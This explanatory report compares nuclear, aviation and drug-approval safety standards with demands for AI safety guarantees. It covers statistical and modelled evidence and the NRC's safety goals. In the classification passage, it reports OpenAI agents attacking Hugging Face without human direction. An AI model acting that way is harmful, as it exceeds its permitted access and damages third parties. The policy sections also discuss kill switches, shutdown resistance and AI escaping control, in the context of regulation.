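# Nuclear, aviation and drug-approval precedents in demands for AI safety guarantees

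## What can a safety claim rest on?

Some advocates of strict AI regulation argue that AI developers should have to meet the safety standards that governments already apply to nuclear reactors, aircraft and medicines. Some add that those industries guarantee safety with numbers or mathematical proofs, and that AI companies should have to do the same.

The US precedents in this comparison come from three federal agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear power plants and inspects them while they operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft designs before airlines may fly them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the evidence on a new drug is good enough to allow its sale.

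A quantitative safety guarantee is a claim that the probability of a stated harm is below a stated number, together with evidence for that claim. The evidence may be a proof, a count of failures in trials, a failure rate calculated from data about components, a careful development process, or the judgement of experienced people. These kinds of evidence establish different things and go wrong in different ways, and only some of them produce a number.

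### Formal proof

A formal proof shows mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a written specification, given stated assumptions. For example, the controller for the traffic lights at a crossroads has a limited number of states, so an engineer can write down the rule "the two roads never have green at the same time" and prove that no sequence of states breaks it. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) calls this a deterministic argument, meaning one that ends in true or false, and puts exhaustive testing of a system's logic in the same class.

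The proof covers every case in the model, including cases that no tester would have thought to try, but the crossroads can still be dangerous. The rule above does not require a pause in which both roads show red, so a controller could turn one road green at the moment it stops the other. The proof would still be valid, but cars could collide. A short circuit could also light a green lamp whatever the controller commands, and the proof does not rule this out because the model does not include the wiring. In both cases the mathematics is correct, but the people who wrote the specification or the model left something out.

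A proof of this kind does not give a failure rate. To calculate a probability of collision from it, someone would have to estimate how often its assumptions fail on real streets.

### Statistical demonstration

A statistical demonstration uses counted trials or hours of use as evidence for a failure rate. For example, a smoke alarm factory might expose a sample of its alarms to smoke and count how many fail to sound.

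Suppose that none do. The true failure rate need not be zero, and the standard formula for confidence bounds breaks down when the count is zero, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out. There is a simple way round this. If each alarm fails with probability p, the chance that one alarm works is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent alarms all work is (1 − p)^n. A long run without failures would be unlikely if p were high, so such a run is evidence against high values of p. To show with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, the tester needs enough trials to satisfy

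(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

For small p this works out at

n ≈ ln(1/(1 − C)) / p

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 95% confidence the top line is ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works backwards: after n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most about 3/n.

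For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the rule gives 3/0.0001, or 30,000 trials. (The exact formula gives 29,956.) The number of trials grows in proportion as the claim gets stricter:

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
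| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

The same rule requires three billion trials for aviation's figure of one in a billion. All of these numbers apply only if no trial fails. If one alarm fails, the tester needs about 47,000 trials, with no second failure, to support the 1-in-10,000 claim at 95% confidence.

Many real samples are far smaller than this. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No major blood vessel injury leading to death or the loss of a limb was reported in any of the series. The upper limit for such injuries, meaning the highest rate compatible with the data, still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations across the series. A small series produces a high limit even if the operation is very safe.

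The formula also depends on conditions that a count cannot check for itself. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets them out for software, and they apply equally well to smoke alarms:

- The trials are independent. If all 30,000 alarms came from one good batch of sensors, the factory has learned much less than the number suggests.
- The trials resemble later use. Engineers call the range and frequency of conditions in which people will use a system its operational profile. Alarms that respond to burning paper in a laboratory may miss a smouldering sofa.
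- The product stays the same. A new supplier for the sensor can make the old evidence worthless.
- The tester can recognise a failure. If a faint chirp that would wake nobody counts as a success, the result is wrong from the start.

If any of these conditions fails, running more trials does not fix the problem. Statisticians have made some progress on independence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a theorem for checking how well confidence in a result holds up when independence is in doubt. The operational profile seems to be the hardest condition to meet for a product that people use in many different ways.

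### Modelled estimate

When failures are too rare to count, engineers can calculate a rate from component data, assumptions and judgement. A hospital's emergency power supply is a small example. Suppose the public grid fails on average 0.05 times a year, and the hospital has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 100. If the generators fail independently, the hospital loses all power

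0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000005 times a year,

or once in 200,000 years on average. Nobody has watched a hospital for that long. The number comes entirely from the model.

Suppose that both generators draw on the same fuel tank, and that 1 time in 1,000 the fuel is bad and neither will start. That adds 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 a year to the risk, which makes the total about eleven times larger. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards. An analyst who forgot the shared tank would understate the risk by that factor even if all the arithmetic were correct.

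Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) applies the same method to whole nuclear plants. Analysts list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, then calculate their frequencies and consequences. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide by NRC staff, states that no practical method can guarantee that analysts have found every important scenario, and that the accidents are generally too rare to validate the models against accident statistics. Analysts can check the parts, such as a component's failure rate, but the overall risk estimate depends on how the model combines them.

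Siu and colleagues object that a simple count of real accidents across the world's reactors treats all of them as interchangeable, although their designs differ and operators have made major safety improvements over the years. The objection is reasonable, and it shows that a count needs a model too, since somebody has to decide which plants belong in the same group.

### Development assurance

Development assurance is confidence in a system based on how people specified, built, reviewed and tested it, without an estimate of its failure rate. A building inspector mostly works this way when approving the wiring in a new house. The inspector checks that a licensed electrician followed the wiring code, that the cables are the right thickness and that somebody tested the circuits, but does not calculate the probability of a fire.

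Safety claims for safety-critical software rest heavily on how the software was developed. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly explain in *Software Safety Arguments* that most standards set out development processes for different levels of criticality, and that developers show software is fit for use mainly by appealing to those standards, with test results and other evidence in support. This assumes that a more demanding process leads to fewer dangerous failures, which is plausible, but a team can complete every review and still build the wrong thing. Bishop and Bloomfield describe the link between following such rules and having the desired property as "indirect".

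Removing many faults can also prevent very few failures. Zhao recounts a classic study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's illustration, fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. People therefore can't infer much about the failure rate from a long list of fixed bugs unless they know how often ordinary use would have triggered those bugs.

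### Expert judgement

A bridge inspector who finds a hairline crack in a steel beam may decide, without calculating anything, that the bridge can stay open until spring. She has seen many cracks and knows which ones tend to grow. Her decision shows that a competent person looked at this case and found the risk acceptable, and it rests on the assumption that her past cases resemble this one.

Regulators accept engineering judgement as evidence, within limits. The NRC's *Draft Terms for Inclusion in RIDM Desktop Glossary*, a list of definitions for risk-informed decision-making, lists engineering judgement as a source of risk information if it draws on credible engineering or experience and covers what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow.

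Expert consensus can be wrong. Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975, the prevailing view was that the most important reactor accident was the break of a large pipe. Siu and colleagues recount that the study, the first comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants, found that a small pipe break could contribute more to the overall risk. Modelling corrected expert judgement in that case, but every model also depends on judgement, because somebody must choose the scenarios and fill the gaps in the data. Proofs and tests depend on it too, through the choice of a specification or an operational profile.

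### What kind of number is it?

Two confusions come up often when people compare safety numbers across industries.

A target, a legal standard and a measured result are different things, but they are easily confused when people discuss reactor safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a target in a policy statement: reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people near a plant already face. The legal standard, from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, is "adequate protection", and Siu and colleagues stress that risk estimates are only one part of the NRC's judgement about whether a plant provides it. A measured result would be a count of accidents over years of operation. If a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) gives a figure below the NRC's goal, the plant has met the target by calculation, without any measurement of the plant as a whole.

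The other confusion is between a frequency and a personal degree of belief. A frequency is the average number of times something happens per year or per trial. A plant that loses outside power 0.05 times a year will on average go 20 years between losses, though two could come in the same month. A degree of belief is how sure a person is of something. An AI researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction from AI is a degree of belief, because there are no past extinctions of this kind to count.

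A single result can include both a frequency and a degree of confidence. If a PRA reports a 95th percentile of 1 in 10,000 a year for severe damage to the reactor's fuel, the 1 in 10,000 is a frequency and the 95% is the assessor's confidence that the true frequency is no higher. The NRC's glossary of risk terms lists "probability" and "frequency" as an example of similar words that people sometimes use incorrectly.

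The 95% in the rule of three describes the test procedure. If smoke alarms failed once in 10,000 uses, a run of 30,000 would still show no failures about 5% of the time. Estimating how likely it is that this factory's alarms are good enough also requires a belief about them from before the test. When the test shows no failures, the estimate can depend a good deal on that prior belief.

### Putting the supports together

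A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A case for using a smoke alarm in a bedroom, for example, does not cover the same alarm in a bakery. Bishop and Bloomfield divide a safety case into claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that connect the two, and they want the author to state the underlying assumptions and judgements explicitly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for its own projects, allows factual, historical, analytical, test and judgemental evidence in the same case. A safety case may therefore include a failure rate, but it does not have to.

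Bishop and Bloomfield point out that a claim can be more robust if it rests on two or more independent arguments, possibly of different kinds. The main advantage is that one argument can make up for a flaw in another. Demonstrating safety to a regulator can be expensive, though. The shutdown software for the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada took around 50 person-years to assess, which Bishop and Bloomfield think was probably more than it took to write. The assessment also delayed the start of the reactor, which cost many millions of dollars.

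Evidence can also build up over time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this might work for a new type of aircraft. The type may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime, while test pilots may manage only about 1,000 before certification. But at first the regulator needs confidence only in perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are in service, and development assurance plus the test flights may provide that. Six months without a failure then supports a claim about the next six months and a larger fleet. The argument works only if the early fleet is small and the aircraft stays much the same as the fleet grows.

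## Who says AI should meet the standards of reactors, aircraft and drugs?

Scientists, campaigners, company heads and a White House official have all compared AI with reactors, aircraft or medicines when discussing how to regulate it, but they ask for different things. Some want a regulator to approve new AI models before release, without specifying what evidence the regulator should require. Others want developers to show that the probability of serious harm is below a stated number. A few want a formal proof of safety, at least for the most capable systems. The exact wording of each demand matters because the same person may ask for an approval process in one speech and a proof in another.

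### Approval before release

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that an agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and have the power to revoke those licences. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deploy a model widely. Neither specified an acceptable failure rate.

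Max Tegmark is an MIT physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) presented the FAA and the FDA to senators as models for regulating AI. He wanted companies to need independent audits and a licence before deploying highly capable models, with the burden of proof on the developer. The auditors would check, among other things, that the expected benefits outweigh the risks. He wanted no licence granted for AI that nobody could understand or control until people could be "absolutely certain" that the safeguards were sufficient.

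On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration might issue an executive order on new AI models that create security vulnerabilities. Companies would release these models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported. Hassett did not mean a mathematical proof. According to Tech Policy Press, although compliance was voluntary for the companies that build the models, President Trump cancelled the draft order an hour before signing it, on the grounds that it might slow innovation.

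The White House later issued an order on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that this order may have created an FDA for AI in practice, though not formally. Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, recounts how the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release, and the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Cato objects that nobody knows what made such models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. This is a fair objection to approval without published criteria. A regulator could answer it by publishing a pass mark, but somebody would have to decide what that mark should be.

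Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his early work on neural networks, said on a podcast in October 2026 that drug companies have to do about a billion dollars' worth of work to "convince the FDA". Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reported that he called a process like that "the very least we should have for AI". The following month, in a *Guardian* interview quoted in Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it*, he asked for "very good statistical evidence" that a model "does more good than harm". He compared releasing AI first and suing later to what happened with thalidomide, a drug from the 1950s that caused severe birth defects. He also backed a plan for mandatory testing and independent evaluation of the most advanced models, supported by Finland's president and 32 other countries, according to Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas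 tudóstól* (2026).

Hinton's second version requires statistics but sets no limit on harm. A model that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice could pass if it helped many more people than it hurt. Tegmark proposed much the same test to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he wants companies to show independent, government-appointed experts that the benefits outweigh the harms, and suggests starting with child safety because it has the most political support.

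David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, is more concerned with how companies prepare a release. He argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should copy the layers of safeguards in aviation and nuclear power, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Chen's (2026) *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes him asking for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". His proposal is closer to development assurance than to a numerical test.

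Opponents of an FDA for AI doubt that the comparison works. AEI, a free-market think tank, objects that AI models are not drugs. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that AI models generate speech, so requiring companies to get permission before releasing one could be an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The essay recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and quick responses to specific threats instead. If the constitutional objection is right, it also applies to a rule that requires a number or a proof, because any such rule would make release depend on permission.

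### A stated probability of harm

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, was one of seven experts who graded six AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024). He commented that "none of the current activity provides any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety". He said such guarantees did not seem possible for giant black boxes trained on vast amounts of data, and that the current technology might therefore be a dead end, since the problem would get harder as the systems grew.

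His remark about current activity describes what companies were doing in 2024. His remark about black boxes is a conjecture, and he words it as one. It counts more against proofs and modelled estimates, which require an analyst to understand the parts of a system, than against testing. A smoke alarm tester, for example, can count failures without opening the case.

Russell returned to the subject several times in 2026. In February he asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. This would require several limits, since a data leak and a lethal epidemic presumably warrant different ones. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he also contrasted AI with European nuclear plants, which he said must keep their failure risk below one in 10 million a year.

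In September Russell cited aircraft and medicines in asking for approval, without naming a number. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just proposed slowing down AI development. Russell told NDTV that merely slowing down was like heading for a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted "a barrier across the track", which companies could cross only after demonstrating that their systems had the necessary safety properties, and he thought Amodei was really asking for this too. In *The Guardian* he pointed out that a new aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), he wrote that if that takes more than a year, so be it.

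Russell also told NDTV that countries need "cast-iron guarantees" that no country or company can build an AI system that escapes human control. Although the phrase sounds like a demand for proof, such guarantees depend on international enforcement as well as engineering.

*Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI website by a member of a European standards group, argues that AI models should be "boundable", meaning that a model will fail with no more than a certain probability or that its failures will stay within predictable limits. Nobody can predict exactly how fast a person will run, but it is safe to say they will stay under 100 kilometres an hour. Similarly, a developer might be able to limit the damage from a failure without knowing how likely failures are.

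### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The Future of Life Institute has combined audits, quantitative risk limits and proofs in a single scheme. An early version appeared in its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), published two days before an international AI summit in Britain. The institute compared 17 documents, from manifestos and open letters to draft laws, against 12 measures. By its count, seven put the burden of proof on the developer, but only four, including its own policy, set quantitative limits on risk. It also listed the FDA, the FAA and the NRC as examples from outside AI and gave each six ticks, apparently one for every measure that also makes sense outside AI, including quantitative limits.

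The institute's own policy had four safety levels. Level 3 covered systems that could cause major harm, and required national authorities to approve a developer's assessment "bounding risk of major harm below authorized levels". Level 4 covered systems that might make artificial general intelligence (AGI) possible, and required an international agency to certify a formal proof that the model met its specifications. The institute defined AGI as AI that can do all economically valuable mental work as well as a human expert.

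The institute wrote that it had broadly modelled its risk limits on aircraft, nuclear and medicine safety, where analysts calculate probabilities for various harms. It added that the probability must account for deliberate attacks. This makes the probability harder to estimate than for accidental hazards such as kitchen fires, because attackers search for inputs that cause a failure.

In a short December talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that AGI without provable safety bounds, or "without quantitative safety bounds at least, should be illegal". He compared this with drugs, which he said are illegal to sell in the US without a quantitative bound on how many people will get bad side effects. He therefore preferred proof but set a quantitative bound as the minimum. By "provable" he meant that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, which is a much stronger standard than persuading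 a judge.

The fullest version of this demand is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). It sorts AI systems by how many of three properties they have to a high degree: autonomy (acting with little human oversight), generality (handling a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (matching human experts at what the system does best).

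| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Qualitative guarantees: national authorities audit the system and try to make it misbehave |
| 2 | Strong in two | The developer registers with its national authority | Quantitative guarantees: authorities approve a company assessment that puts the risk of major harm below authorised levels |
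| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | The authority approves a safety and security plan | Formal guarantees: authorities certify a company's formal proof that the system meets its specifications |
| 4 | More than 10^27 computing operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

The specifications in Tier 3 include cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and robustness to malicious use. The 2023 version also included alignment with human values, which the institute has since dropped. The company would have to prove that the system will never resist being turned off. The institute expects AI to help by writing verifiable code that companies can deploy instead of unverifiable neural networks.

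Some of the classifications are odd. The institute gives MuZero, a program that taught itself board games and video games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. That puts it in Tier 2, so its developer would need an approved figure for its risk of causing major harm. OpenAI's o3, a model that can answer PhD-level science questions, was also in Tier 2 in February 2025. More recent systems may belong in a higher tier. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 carried out a complex attack without human direction, which seems to meet the institute's definition of strong autonomy. If they are also strong in the other two properties, the scheme requires a proof about them, not just a risk figure.

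The institute does not say what the authorised levels of risk in Tier 2 should be. It defends the tier by saying that other industries with powerful technology already have to provide quantitative guarantees, and it gives two examples:

- US nuclear power plants are allowed only if government-appointed experts approve a company study "quantifying the annual meltdown risk as less than one in a million".
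- The FDA approves only drugs "whose side effects are quantified below an acceptable level".

The claim about reactors is specific enough to check. If it is true, one in a million is a legal standard rather than a target, and the government would refuse any plant with a higher figure. The claim about drugs is vaguer, since the institute does not name the acceptable level or say whether it applies to each side effect or to all of them together. It also goes further than Tegmark's 2023 talk, in which he said that a drug company must have some bound on how many people suffer side effects. The 2025 version adds that the rate must be low enough.

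### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

Much of the academic work that compares AI with nuclear technology is about bombs and treaties. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and policy. She sorted them into four areas: the early development and control of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Nuclear power regulation comes up mainly in the last of these, which she describes as relatively new.

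Some researchers in that area study the NRC and the FAA as possible blueprints for an AI regulator, while others are more interested in nuclear liability law or in how the nuclear industry reports and investigates accidents. One proposal that Hatz describes would require developers to show that they keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance, so the demand for a number has some academic support. Another recommends formal verification where feasible.

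Critics of the nuclear analogy say the technologies are too different. AI is software with uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its risks far more than governments disagreed about the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the analogy can still be useful. Researchers can draw on it for concepts for thinking about strategy and for warnings about what failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Tegmark gave one such warning in his statement to senators. He argued that poor oversight led to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, after which the US authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years, and that weak regulation could stall AI in the same way.

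Hatz's defence is less useful to someone who wants to copy a particular rule, because she accepts that transferring a policy directly would require the two fields to be very similar. The institute proposes this kind of transfer when it argues for Tier 2, saying that AI companies should have to provide what reactor operators already provide.

### Where the demands part

Nearly all of these proposals would shift the burden of proof to companies. Companies now decide for themselves whether a model is ready, as Entrepreneur notes. Under the proposals, they would first have to convince an independent authority, and a model without good enough evidence would stay off the market.

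The main disagreement is over what counts as good enough. A regulator with a general power of approval can accept weaker evidence for a very useful model. A numerical limit removes some of that freedom, and people will then dispute whether the evidence supports the figure. If the law requires a proof, they will argue about the specification instead.

The stricter demands could also amount to a ban. If Russell is right that black boxes cannot support a quantitative guarantee, no developer could show that a current frontier model met a numerical limit, however safe the model was in practice. Some advocates would accept a ban. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for an immediate pause on all AI systems that did not meet its standards.

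Arguments for numerical limits also depend on more facts about the precedents than arguments for approval do. Hinton's comparison requires only that companies may not sell a new drug until the FDA agrees. The institute's argument for Tier 2 depends on what regulators measure and which figures they require. If its claims about reactors and drugs are wrong, the institute could still argue for numerical limits on the grounds that advanced AI might do more damage than a reactor, but it could no longer say that it is asking AI companies only for what other industries already do.

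## Must a reactor be shown to have a meltdown risk below one in a million?

No US rule requires this, although the Future of Life Institute cites such a requirement in arguing for numerical limits on AI risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a guideline of one in a million a year, but it applies to a large release of radioactive material from the plant, which is rarer and worse than a meltdown, and meeting it is not a condition for a licence. The NRC's benchmark for severe damage to a reactor's fuel is 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times less strict.

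NRC staff still use risk estimates to judge whether the agency's rules are good enough, to compare reactor designs and to decide which upgrades are worth their cost.

### The 1986 safety goals

For its first two decades, the US nuclear industry had no method for calculating the overall risk of an accident. Regulators relied on cautious assumptions and on defence in depth, which means giving a plant several layers of protection in case one fails. They did not directly address the question of how safe is safe enough, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official history from 2025.

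That changed after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two months later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, recommended that the agency consider numerical safety goals. The committee accepted that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought numbers could provide a yardstick for that judgement.

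The commissioners who head the NRC issued their final policy statement in August 1986, after a two-year trial of an earlier version. It contains two goals in words:

- People should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from the operation of nuclear plants.
- The risk to society should be comparable to or lower than the risk from other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

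Two health objectives quantify these goals. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. NRC-endorsed guidance for advanced reactors translates these limits into annual risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

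The commissioners chose 0.1% because they thought it was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern. They added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. Many companies in the industry had asked for 1%.

Both objectives limit the risk to a person, so they do not directly limit how often reactors may melt down. A meltdown kills a neighbour only if radioactive material escapes and reaches them in a large enough dose. A plant that melted down once in 10,000 years on average would still meet the objective for prompt deaths as long as each meltdown had less than a 1 in 200 chance of killing the average neighbour.

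The commissioners called their numbers "aiming points". They wrote that the goals did not replace the NRC's regulations and could not be the sole basis for a licensing decision, although staff could treat relevant risk information as one factor.

The goals also don't cover sabotage or the theft of nuclear material, because the commissioners saw no basis for measuring those risks. The NRC instead deals with sabotage through security rules. Plants must be able to defend themselves against an attacking force that the NRC describes in advance, and mock attackers test the guards. The Future of Life Institute wanted its probabilities for AI to include deliberate attacks, so on this point it asked for more than the nuclear goals provide.

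The NRC's safety goals also leave out land contamination. Callan (1997), in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective to a Fundamental Commission Safety Goal*, listed this among the concerns people had raised since 1986. Callan, the NRC's executive director for operations, cited Chernobyl as evidence that contamination can greatly damage society. When NRC staff proposed changes to the policy statement in 2000, they still advised against a numerical goal for land because their predictions of contamination were too uncertain. The Fukushima accident in 2011 forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but the commissioners responded only by updating the agency's cost-benefit guidance.

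### Core damage and large releases

Predicting deaths requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and the effects of radiation, so NRC staff usually work with earlier events in an accident. Core-damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents that severely damage the fuel per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Large-release frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that release a large amount of radioactive material outside the plant.

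A reactor's containment, the thick structure around it, exists mainly to stop a meltdown from causing a large release of radioactive material. Around half of the core at Three Mile Island melted, but the containment held and little radioactive material escaped.

| Annual figure | What it applies to | Status at the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10 million | An average neighbour's risk of prompt death | Translation of a 1986 health objective |
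| 2 in a million | An average neighbour's risk of fatal cancer | Translation of a 1986 health objective |
| 1 in 10,000 | Severe core damage | Benchmark since 1990 |
| 1 in 100,000 | A large release before nearby people can evacuate | Guideline for changes to existing plants |
| 1 in a million | A large release | Guideline proposed in 1986, with no agreed definition of "large" |

The commissioners included the 1-in-10,000 figure in their trial goals in 1983 and dropped it from the final statement in 1986. They brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules that prevent accidents. In the same decision, they wrote that such numerical objectives "should not be used as licensing standards or requirements" because the uncertainties in the calculations were still too large.

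The advisory committee later asked for the core-damage figure to become a fundamental safety goal. Callan pointed out that it was stricter than the health objectives, so some plants would meet those objectives but miss the new goal. In 2001 the commissioners declined to issue a revised statement, and according to the NRC history, the 1986 text has not changed since.

The 1986 statement proposed the large-release guideline for further study without defining a large release, and the staff spent years looking for a definition. They concluded that at a frequency of one in a million, any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. In 1993 the commissioners let the staff stop looking. Large-release frequency remained a measure for new designs, but in 2012 the commissioners decided that each new plant should switch to the early-release measure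 by the time workers first load its fuel.

It is easy to see how people confuse the two figures. Both describe severe accidents, both are rates per reactor-year, and both come out of the same risk assessment. But the difference is large. The NRC has also used a benchmark under which the containment should fail in no more than one in ten core-damage accidents. Combining this with the core-damage benchmark gives

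1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 a year

for a release. A plant could therefore meet both benchmarks exactly and still have ten times the release frequency in the 1986 guideline. Its meltdown frequency would be a hundred times higher than the institute's supposed limit.

### Where one in a million came from

The figure is older than the safety goals. In 1973 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, suggested that serious reactor accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. They defined a serious accident by the dose of radiation it caused: more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.)

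Three years later the advisory committee proposed the same frequency to Congress as an interim criterion, but for a different event, a serious accident, by which it meant one with consequences similar to the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner. In April 1986 it recommended one in a million again, this time for a very large release of radioactive material, and the commissioners included a similar guideline in their policy statement that August.

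For more than a decade the number stayed the same, but the event it applied to changed. None of these versions set a limit on meltdowns themselves. The committee's 1980 trial goals used 1 in 10,000 for large-scale melting of the fuel. The committee doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with very high confidence, because sabotage, earthquakes and other events could cause multiple failures. This is a strong objection to the rule the institute describes, and it came from people who favoured numerical goals.

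### What a licence requires

Congress never defined "adequate protection", the legal standard for reactor safety, and left regulators to work out what it meant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 1990 that it was a case-by-case finding for each plant and site, and that it did not need a formal link to the safety goals.

In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it meets the agency's requirements, which cover areas such as emergency cooling, fire protection, component quality and operator training. If new information reveals an unforeseen hazard, the NRC can impose requirements beyond its existing rules.

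Risk estimates have more influence on improvements beyond adequate protection. The NRC can order an operator to make such an improvement only if it shows that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. Staff use core-damage frequency to screen these proposals. If a change would reduce the frequency by at least 1 in 10,000 a year, they count the benefit as clearly substantial.

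The NRC licensed most of today's US plants without requiring a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). In 1988 it asked operators to search their plants for weaknesses that could lead to severe accidents, and most of them used PRAs, which varied in quality. Part 52, a set of licensing rules introduced in 1989, requires companies that want approval for a standard design to describe a PRA of the design and its results. NRC staff review the assessment and compare its results with the agency's goals, but the regulations don't set a maximum core-damage frequency.

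General Electric and a research body for the electricity industry had adopted a stricter target for future reactors, a 1 in 100,000 chance of severe core damage a year. In 1990 the NRC's commissioners praised the target but refused to make it a requirement.

Some designers now claim much lower figures. Westinghouse calculated a core-damage frequency of about 5 in 10 million a year for its AP1000, the design of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The institute's number therefore roughly fits Westinghouse's calculation for this one design, but the company did not need a number that low to get a licence.

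### Figures in other countries

Holmberg and Knochenhauer (2009) observe in *Challenges in the Application of Probabilistic Safety Goals for Nuclear Power Plants* that countries define and use their safety goals differently. This matters for Stuart Russell's claim that European nuclear plants must keep their failure risk below one in 10 million a year.

*Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* sets a target for the likelihood of severe core damage of about 1 in 10,000 a year at existing plants and 1 in 100,000 a year at future ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, set up the advisory group that published it to formulate shared principles where possible. The IAEA can advise governments but cannot take over their responsibility for safety.

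Finland's regulator also uses 1 in 100,000 for core damage in new plants, with a separate limit of 5 in 10 million for a large release. European Union law requires new plants to be designed to avoid early or large releases, but does not give a frequency.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has two benchmarks for the risk of an accident that would kill 100 people or more, including later deaths from cancer. It expects the risk at new sites to be no higher than 1 in 100,000 a year, and its objective for a modern plant is 1 in 10 million a year. The law itself requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so an operator may have to do more even after meeting a benchmark, or may be able to justify a plant that misses the objective.

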